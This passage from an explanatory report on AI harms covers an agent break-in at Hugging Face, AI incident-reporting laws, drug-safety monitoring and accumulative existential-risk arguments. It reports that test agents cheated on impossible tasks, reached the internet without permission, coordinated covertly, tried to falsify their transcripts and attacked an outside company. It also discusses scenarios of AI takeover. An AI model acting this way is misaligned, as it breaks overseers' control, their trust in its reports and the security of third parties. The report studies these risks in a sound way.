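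OpenAI also had direct evidence, because some of its staff saw an agent using a message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on these and other signs. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They fixed the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. Agents were posting again within a day or so of the restart.

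No published account shows that anyone expected hundreds of agents with different tasks to divide up the work, give one another orders and attack an outside company. The number of agents and the way they organised themselves seem to have been new. It is therefore true that nobody foresaw the incident's scale or target, but people had foreseen the cheating, the unauthorised internet access and the messages. Someone who knew about all three in June could reasonably have worried about what tens of thousands of agents would do together, but nobody seems to have known about all three.

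### Whether it was a "normal accident"

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two features, however carefully people run the systems. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

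The break-in fits the first feature well. OpenAI had given agents a shared service so that they could install software, had trained some of them to work in teams, and had given them tasks that turned out to be impossible. Each decision was reasonable by itself, but together they produced agents with a strong reason to cheat, a way to reach each other and some practice at cooperating. Perrow also warned that safety measures can add to complexity, and here the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts because they believed they were being checked for cheating.

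The second feature fits less well. The attack itself moved fast. On 11 July, less than 12 hours passed between one agent finding a way to read Hugging Face's files and another running code on its servers. But OpenAI had about six weeks between the first internal sightings and the break-in. It could also have stopped the tests at any time without harming anyone, whereas the operators of a nuclear plant still have to cool the reactor after they shut it down.

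Perrow's critics would stress those six weeks. In 2001, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was a management failure, because warnings from earlier incidents had not reached the people who needed them. OpenAI's account of late May describes a very similar problem. Critics also object that nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call an accident "normal" once it has happened.

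Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous systems with few serious accidents. They attributed this to backups, constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more near-accidents than La Porte and Roberts's group would have expected, and the organisations involved often learned little from them.

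The evidence from OpenAI supports the critics on this accident, since better internal reporting in May, or monitoring in July, would have had a good chance of preventing it. Perrow's theory is more useful for thinking about future accidents, because OpenAI and its competitors will keep running large numbers of agents on shared systems, and the next harmful combination may not involve a message board or a scoring program. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so their staff don't get the years of practice with much the same equipment that an aircraft carrier's crew learns from.

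## How laws and reporting schemes treat harm spread over many people

The break-in at Hugging Face had a date, a victim and a long trail of messages, so investigators could reconstruct most of it. The slower harms in the earlier cases usually have none of these. Whether a company must report such a harm depends on how the law defines harm.

To compare the definitions, suppose a chatbot recommends anti-inflammatory painkillers a little too readily, and ten million users follow the advice. Without the advice, 1% of them would get a stomach ulcer in a given year. The advice raises this to 1.1%, so 110,000 people get ulcers instead of 100,000. If one ulcer in 20 bleeds badly enough to put someone in hospital, 500 of the 10,000 extra cases are serious injuries.

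### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that develop frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's main concept is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

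- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The 500 serious injuries are ten times the threshold, but each ulcer is a separate event. A lawyer might argue that the single incident was the software update that introduced the bad advice, but the ulcers still wouldn't count, because recommending a painkiller is not on the law's list. Deleting the words "single incident" would not be enough to bring this kind of harm under the law. SB 53 also excludes information that people can easily find in similar form elsewhere, which includes a great deal of health advice.

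The Hugging Face break-in comes closer, since cyberattacks are on the list, but nobody has reported 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to falsify their records might qualify, depending on how one reads "materially".

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required annual independent audits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and the audits and replaced "critical harm"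 with California's "catastrophic risk". The threshold fell from 100 victims to just over 50, but a single incident must now cause all the deaths or injuries.

The amended Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, but the same definitions apply, so if a doctor noticed the extra ulcers, they would not count as an incident under either law.

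Either state could widen its definition later. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the office that enforces it to recommend changes to any part of the Act in an annual report.

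### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims. *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks increase with a model's reach. A small risk to ten million people seems to fit this definition much better than it fits the American laws. Because the definition includes actual harm, an effect that nobody predicted can also count once someone has found it.

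But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A much older chatbot could recommend too many painkillers too, so the company could argue that the ulcers result from popularity and ordinary carelessness, and are not a systemic risk.

Companies can show that they comply with these rules by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists public health among the types of risk that companies must consider, and public mental health among the examples. It also treats a risk that grows with a model's reach as more likely to be systemic. But companies only have to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They identify any others themselves,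 so they may leave out harms they have not thought of.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is separate, and it is far broader than California's in one respect, because serious harm to one person's health is enough, whether the AI system caused it directly or indirectly. Under the code, companies have 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health once they know their model was involved, and they must report if they think it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm. That works for a case like the man with bromide poisoning, if the company learns of it. But only 500 of the 5,500 serious ulcers, or one in 11, would not have happened without the chatbot's advice, and nothing distinguishes those patients from the rest, so a company could reasonably decide that none of the ulcers is reportable.

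The Act comes closest to recognising cumulative harm in its definition of a "widespread infringement", which covers breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), companies must report these breaches as well as serious incidents. But the duty applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which general chatbots usually aren't. A chatbot that encourages people too much to take painkillers may not be breaking any law either.

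| Definition | What it covers | Would the extra ulcers count? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | No |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Large effects on public health and other interests, specific to the most advanced capabilities | Possibly |
| Serious incident (EU) | Among other things, death or serious harm to one person's health | Only a case that someone could trace to the chatbot |
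| Widespread infringement (EU) | Breaches of EU law that harm people in several countries | Only if the advice broke the law and the system was high-risk |

### Whether narrow thresholds make sense

A company can tell within 72 hours that a cyberattack has shut down a hospital, but not that stomach ulcers have become a tenth more common among its users. A fine of up to $3 million for failing to report the increase would punish the company for not knowing something that nobody knew. Clear thresholds also reduce arguments about who has to report. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies complain that many terms in the EU's broader wording are vague or undefined.

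The burden of reporting is another reason. If companies had to report every suspected case, the regulator in the example might receive 110,000 reports of ulcers and have no way to pick out the 10,000 that matter. Reports of real emergencies could get lost among them. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier of AI development.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these laws cover only a handful of developers and only the most extreme events. They consider even the EU's definition of a serious incident too narrow, because the definition leaves out harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports, so most AI use worldwide was outside any reporting scheme.

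The arguments for narrow thresholds are persuasive for urgent reports about single events, but they don't apply to regular statistics. A company could publish, say every six months, how often its chatbot recommends a painkiller and how often a panel of doctors disagrees, without anyone having to attribute a particular ulcer to the chatbot. Neither American law requires such figures. The European code does require companies to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the code specifies no method for analysing the results.

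### Lawsuits and consumer protection

The RAISE Act doesn't let individuals sue over violations of the Act, but it leaves their existing legal rights intact. A user with an ulcer could still bring a product liability claim, arguing that the chatbot was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes such claims easier there because it explicitly treats software as a product.

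In an ordinary American or British civil case, the claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The chatbot caused one in 11 of the ulcers, so on the statistics alone, the chance that it caused any particular one is about 9%. All 110,000 patients could sue and lose, including the 10,000 whose ulcers the chatbot did cause. A few might do better with individual evidence, such as a transcript and a medical history with no other likely cause.

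Consumer protection law is better suited to small losses, because a regulator can act for everyone at once. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices that cause substantial injury, and under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. This is almost exactly the principle the AI laws lack, and it would suit the many small losses in the kettle example.

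The commission also has to show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A company could answer that it warned users to check the chatbot's advice, and that the chatbot saved them millions of hours. Before any of this, someone has to notice the harm and show that the chatbot increased it.

### How researchers found the danger of Vioxx

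Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. Doctors can report suspected harm from a medicine, and the regulator checks whether that drug and that illness appear together more often than expected. This works well for rare illnesses, because ten people with bromide poisoning who had all taken the same pill would soon attract attention, but it works badly for common ones, such as the heart attacks linked to the painkiller Vioxx.

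Merck sold Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, largely to people with arthritis. Many were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor could not tell from one patient's heart attack whether the drug had caused it. Suppose 1% of such patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug doubles this to 2%. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see about one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, and would have little reason to suspect the drug. But if 2,300 people took the drug for a year and another 2,300 took a placebo, about 46 people on the drug would have heart attacks, compared with about 23 on the placebo.

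The comparisons for Vioxx came from trials that Merck had started for other reasons. One, published in 2000, tested whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, and without a placebo group the trial couldn't show whether this was true. A later trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, did have a placebo group. Patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

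Researchers also used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. The records showed which drugs members had taken and who had later had heart attacks, so the researchers could compare Vioxx users with people on other painkillers. They could then estimate the extra cases nationwide from the difference in risk, the number of people who took Vioxx, and how long they took it. This is the formula for aggregate harm with the counterfactual included, and it doesn't require anyone to know which patients the drug harmed.

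The Vioxx case reflects poorly on drug monitoring at the time. The drug was on sale for five years, and the decisive evidence against it came from a trial about bowel growths. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to build a more active system. The resulting system, Sentinel, lets researchers search insurance claims and health records for patterns of harm without waiting for doctors to suspect a problem.

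### What AI monitoring lacks

A similar system for chatbots would need a record of exposure. A prescription shows who received a drug, how much and when. AI companies keep logs of conversations, but outsiders can't search them, and the logs rarely show whether a user followed the chatbot's advice.

It would also need a product that stays the same long enough to study. A Vioxx tablet in 2004 was the same drug as in 1999. OpenAI updated GPT‑4o every few months, and even a single version gives different people different answers. By the time a study of a harm had finished, the version that caused it would probably be gone.

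The largest gap is in data on outcomes. Kaiser Permanente had prescriptions and hospital visits in the same records, but OpenAI does not know which of its users have been to hospital, and hospitals seldom record what a patient asked a chatbot.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of a harm from 1% to 1.1%, a study would need about 163,000 people in each group, about 70 times as many as for a rise from 1% to 2%. Hardly any drug trial is that large, but a study of that size would need only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, so finding enough people would be easier than the rest of the work.

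AI companies also have an advantage over drug companies, because they can randomly assign users to different versions of a product at almost no cost. OpenAI did this in the A/B test of its April 2025 update, but it measured ratings and usage. It could ask volunteers to let it link their accounts to their medical records, give half of them an update three months early, and compare the two groups' health. Three months would be too short to detect some harms. Many people would also refuse to share their medical records with an AI company, so an independent body would probably have to hold them.

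### Databases built from news reports

Without such data, most public counts of AI harm come from the news. Mengesha and colleagues examined the two best-known databases. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit reports, listed 1,460 incidents when they wrote. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to sort news articles. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could have led to harm).

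The difference comes partly from how each database is built. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so the monitor may count a case again when a newspaper returns to it a month later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

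The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's announcement of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm. The increase reflects a change in what companies and researchers had published, although on a graph it would look like a surge in harm.

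An event also has to pass several filters before it enters a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within its scope. If half of all events passed each of these six filters, 1.6% would reach the database. If only one in ten passed the first two, as might happen with a slow harm that is hard to trace, 0.06% would. The database would then contain 25 times as many dramatic events as slow ones, even if both were equally common. (The pass rates are invented.)

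Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No individual can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and a bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem. Like doctors' reports about drugs, news databases can show that a kind of harm exists and how it happened, but they are a poor guide to how common it is or whether it is increasing.

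### A framework for monitoring AI incidents

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework meant to help researchers learn more from this imperfect evidence. It begins with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, or experts can't agree on a range, they give no estimate.

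The framework puts each problem into one of four categories. A problem is "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure isn't. If exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "receding" when it isn't.

In their main worked case, they estimate the number of conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No single source has this number, so they multiply their estimate of the number of American chatbot users by the 0.15% weekly share that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, then apply failure rates from OpenAI's tests of its models. Those rates are about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

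| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by about two-thirds, while the share of conversations containing one fell by nearly half. The framework classifies the problem as mitigating, with a weight of 59%, compared with 10% for escalating and 32% for the evidence being too weak to tell. Mengesha and colleagues stress that a mitigating problem can still cause more total harm every year, as this one appears to.

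The yearly totals don't show the much better trend late in 2025. The estimated number of American users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the same share of users and the same failure rates gives about 31,000 bad replies a week at the start and 29,000 at the end. Weekly harm had therefore fallen back to roughly its original level, despite the sevenfold growth in users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't detect a rise and fall within a single year, because it compares whole years.

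The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the direction. OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The 0.15% comes from one company in one month of 2025, and the estimate applies it to every chatbot over two years. Estimated exposure therefore grows only with the number of users, which leaves out any increase in how much people confide in chatbots. The 4 million figure counts bad replies rather than injuries. Some of those replies may have contributed to a death, and many may have had no effect.

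Mengesha and colleagues also worked through three cases that involve deliberate attacks. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try. The framework also doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of, since an analyst must name a harmful event before counting it.

### Long-term studies and access to company data

Researchers could find some unforeseen harms by following a large group of people for years and recording many outcomes, whether or not anyone suspected a link with AI. Heart researchers have run studies like this since the 1940s. A study of 100,000 people, half of whom regularly asked a chatbot for health advice, could detect a rise in ulcers from 1% to about 1.2%, but not a rise to 1.1%.

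Even in a large study, people would decide for themselves how they use chatbots, which is the problem that weakened the research on heavy chatbot use and loneliness. People who ask a chatbot about sore joints probably take more painkillers anyway, and that difference could easily outweigh an effect as small as a tenth. A long-term study is therefore more useful for raising suspicions than for confirming them, and a randomised comparison would have to follow.

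Both kinds of study depend on data that companies hold. The European code (Samwald and colleagues) opens companies to some scrutiny. It commits them to giving a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. With this access, researchers can find out what a model would tell a thousand imaginary patients with sore joints, but not what it told real patients or what happened to them afterwards.

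The code mentions supporting academic research into a model's effects, but only as one example of how companies might monitor their models. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, goes further by requiring the largest online platforms (including social media) and search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. This duty applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services.

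Researchers with full access to conversations would still lack the users' medical records. The most practical arrangement may be for volunteers to donate both, as patients already do for some medical research. Volunteers tend to be healthier and better educated than average, so a study of them would probably underestimate harm among the users most at risk.

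## Whether small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Ten thousand extra ulcers a year would be a serious public health problem, but hospitals could treat them and life would go on much as before. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a mixture of smaller harms could be much worse if it weakened courts, markets, news media and governments. Society might then lose its ability to repair damage, and a shock it would once have survived could destroy it.

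The arguments in this section are about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline so severe that humanity never recovers. Most people doubt that current AI systems could cause one, so the arguments concern the coming decades.

### From small disturbances to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to such a catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. That event is usually the creation of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the standard example, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because people might switch it off and because it can use their bodies as raw material for paperclips.

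Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions lead to collapse in five steps:

1. **Disturbance.** AI systems cause local problems, such as a software bug in one model or a wave of fake news reports.
2. **Spread.** The problems reach other systems that depend on the first, much as one failed power station can overload its neighbours.
3. **Amplification.** Problems make each other worse. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and trust declines further.
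4. **Threshold.** Damage reaches a level at which institutions can no longer correct themselves.
5. **Trigger.** A further shock, which may be modest, sets off failures everywhere.

The first three steps are familiar from other technologies. In August 2003 a software bug disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, operators missed some failing power lines, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. But engineers restored most of the supply within a few days. The last two steps are controversial because they require a society that can't recover like this.

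Kasirzadeh doesn't specify a value for the threshold, but suggests that researchers could estimate it from historical precedents, risk assessments and expert opinion, and update it as conditions change. Until someone estimates it, nobody can say how close a society is to collapse, and a society's survival so far can't refute the hypothesis.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices such as fridges and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories design deadlier pathogens with AI. People censor themselves because they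 assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe official announcements, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors in the chaos. Regional conflicts grow into wars, while countries busy with their own emergencies fail to organise a common response.

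The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is. She uses it to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a superintelligence, and that harms regulators usually treat as separate social problems could contribute to one. The scenario shows that a catastrophe could conceivably happen this way.

The story is less convincing as an example of small harms adding up. American unemployment peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression, so losing 40% of jobs would be a disaster by itself. An attack on the power grids of three continents would also be a very large shock. Someone could accept every step of the story and conclude only that several very large harms at once might end civilisation. A better example would use a shock that today's society would easily survive, such as a regional blackout or the failure of one bank, and explain why the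 society of 2040 would not survive it.

### When harm can become permanent without a trigger

Other writers describe slow catastrophes that need no triggering event. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early account in his online essay *What failure looks like* (2019). People train AI systems by measuring results, and some things are much easier to measure than others. A city can easily count reported crimes, for example, but not unreported ones. An AI system rewarded for lowering the number of reported crimes might reduce crime, or it might make reports harder to file.

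Christiano worries that AI systems will become very good at improving measured results while the things people care about improve more slowly or get worse. As these systems take over more of companies and governments, people would find it harder to understand what is going wrong, and their judgment would have less influence. GPT‑4o's flattery, which thumbs-up ratings helped to cause, is a small example of the same problem, although users noticed it within days. Christiano also describes a more sudden catastrophe, in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence all fail at once during a war or another crisis.

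*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who then spend it on things they want, so companies have a reason to make those things. Governments need taxpayers, staff and soldiers, which has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI does most of the work, these incentives weaken even if nobody abolishes wages or elections. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

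Competition could make the change hard to stop. A company that requires human approval for every purchase may lose business to a faster rival. The winners can then spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes laws to protect human workers less likely. This process involves whole societies, whereas the conversations in which users adopted Claude's moral judgments each involved one person.

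In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many struggle to afford food even as the economy grows quickly. Neither outcome requires an AI system to malfunction or plot against anyone.

The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that AI will replace nearly all human work and that institutions serve people mainly because the institutions need them. Oil-rich states provide a rough test of the second assumption. Many governments funded by oil are undemocratic, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens for money. Norway still needs its workers, though, so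 it can't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) comes closest to the accumulative hypothesis. A polycrisis is a set of problems that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that the combined result could be an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds anything like the paperclip maximiser.

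His explanation of how the harms interact is more specific than Kasirzadeh's. Some harms reduce society's general ability to solve problems, so every other harm becomes harder to deal with:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the effects and have little reason to help.
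- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

Bales sees three ways small harms could add up to a permanent loss. A small group could gain lasting control, people could hand over most important decisions to competing AI systems, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. The last combines the two hypotheses, because slow damage makes a decisive takeover more likely to succeed.

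Bales says only that this danger is plausible enough to study, and compares his approach to that of NASA engineers who consider how a mission might fail without claiming that it will. He therefore leaves out most benefits, such as AI that strengthens cyber defences. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show whether harm will exceed benefit. Some of his examples are also far from catastrophic. A 2017 cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and he accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. On the other hand, the paper, finished in February 2025, calls the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that this is no longer true.

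### Why a catastrophe might need a decisive event

The philosopher Toby Ord, by contrast, uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total (*The Precipice*, 2020, quoted by Kasirzadeh). For him, an existential catastrophe is the moment when humanity fails for good.

Part of this disagreement is about wording. The accumulative route also ends with a trigger, so a historian could attribute the same collapse to that trigger or to the decades of harm before it. Ord's book discusses conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without being catastrophes themselves, such as war between great powers. He could classify a loss of trust caused by AI the same way.

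The more important disagreement is about how hard it is to destroy a civilisation permanently. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population in a few years, yet European civilisation survived. Civilisations have also arisen independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors of a collapse could build another. Slow harm would be existential only if every country and every later generation failed to recover from it, whereas a sudden event leaves no time to try. Ord still takes the risk from AI seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten.

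Kasirzadeh replies that past collapses were regional, whereas a modern failure can spread everywhere, as Covid did. But global connections also sped up the response to Covid. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, researchers around the world worked from it, and countries were vaccinating people by December. Since these connections can speed up repair as well as damage, they are not in themselves a reason to expect collapse.

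Ord's argument from recovery applies less well to gradual disempowerment. The survivors of a plague still own the land and can plant crops again, but people who had lost control of the economy and the state to AI systems would have to take it back from systems more capable than they are. That kind of recovery has no close historical precedent.

### Why society might have time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of a technology from its diffusion, the slower process of organisations learning to use it. Factories gained little from electricity at first because owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed little else. Large gains came around forty years after the first power stations, once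 owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

If AI follows this pattern, a hospital will have to change its procedures, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators before it can hand over its decisions to a better model. Each step is a chance to notice problems while they are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor also take slow harms such as inequality and loss of trust seriously, and consider them more important than AI takeover. They differ from the accumulative hypothesis mainly in expecting societies to have enough time to respond. They recommend preparing for many kinds of failure instead of focusing on preventing one disaster.

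User numbers exaggerate how quickly AI is changing the way people live and work. Chatbots have spread much faster than electricity did, but someone who asks one for recipes has not reorganised her life around it. A better example of rapid change is the software company that doubled its output with AI and let far more code through without human review. A software company can remove a safeguard far more quickly than a hospital can, and hospitals may well buy software from such companies.

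### Whether benefits and correction outpace harm

A more optimistic argument is that technology usually does more good than harm, and that people correct the harm once they see it. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before the age of five, compared with about one in 25 today. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which were damaging the ozone layer, and the layer is now slowly recovering. AI could speed up such corrections by detecting fraud, finding software flaws or helping scientists notice an unexpected pattern of illness.

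Leaded petrol is a less encouraging example. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Leaded petrol was cheap, it harmed people slowly and in ways that were hard to trace, and the companies that sold it disputed the evidence. Many of the harms in this debate have similar features.

The benefits of AI don't automatically make up for damage to institutions. If AI detects a woman's cancer early, she gains a great deal, but her local news doesn't become any more reliable. Benefits reduce the risk of collapse mainly when they help society repair the damage, for instance by funding courts or giving people more time to check what they read.

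Kulveit and colleagues accept that technological change has usually made people better off. They say this is because earlier machines made workers more productive or replaced only narrow tasks, so economies still needed people. If AI removes that need, history is a poor guide. This is a fair point about the distant future, but it has little bearing on the next few years, when companies and states will still need most of their workers.

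Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues always makes the danger worse. Society hardly fights back in these scenarios, whereas real people form unions, strike, vote and riot. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely, because the European Union's social security systems might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

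The objection is largely right but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and her 2040 scenario includes protests, but these only add to the disorder, and she doesn't consider whether they might force a government to change course. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't.

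There is some historical evidence for both sides. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. But later generations of workers won the vote, shorter hours and safer factories, which made industrialisation much less harmful.

Jedlička thinks the worst disruptions may instead come from people's expectations of advanced AI, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Groups that depend on AI for their income could come into conflict with groups that have lost their jobs to it. Resistance might therefore prevent a slow decline but cause a violent crisis.

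### A simple model of harm and repair

Much of this disagreement comes down to whether repair keeps up with harm. A small model makes that explicit:

**damage next year = damage this year + new harm − repair**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI causes 10 units of new harm in the first year (year 0), that this amount grows by 30% a year, and that society can repair at most 20 units a year. Repair includes everything that undoes harm, from court rulings and new laws to people learning which sources to distrust, but it can't reduce damage below zero.

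| Year | New harm | Most that society can repair | Unrepaired damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 20 | 27.7 |
| 6 | 48.3 | 20 | 55.9 |

Damage starts to build up in year 3. Until then, someone who looked only at unrepaired damage would see nothing wrong, although harm was growing quickly. If the ability to repair also grew by 30% a year, harm would never overtake it, but if that ability grew by 20%, harm would overtake it in year 9. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect repair to keep pace, while Kasirzadeh fears it won't.

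In the model, whether harm keeps accelerating can also matter more than where the unknown threshold is. If harm keeps accelerating, society collapses in year 6 with a threshold of 50 units of damage and in year 11 with a threshold of 500, so a threshold ten times as high delays collapse by only five years. If harm levelled off at 30 units a year, damage would grow by only 10 units a year, and the higher threshold would delay collapse by 45 years.

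In the model so far, damage doesn't affect society's ability to repair it. Kasirzadeh and Bales both think it does. Suppose that every 10 units of unrepaired damage reduce yearly repair by one unit, and that new harm now stays constant. Then a shock, such as a large cyberattack, adds damage all at once.

| New harm each year | Shock needed to cause collapse | Years to recover from a shock of 10 |
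|---|---|---|
| 10 | more than 100 | 2 |
| 15 | more than 50 | 3 |
| 18 | more than 20 | 8 |

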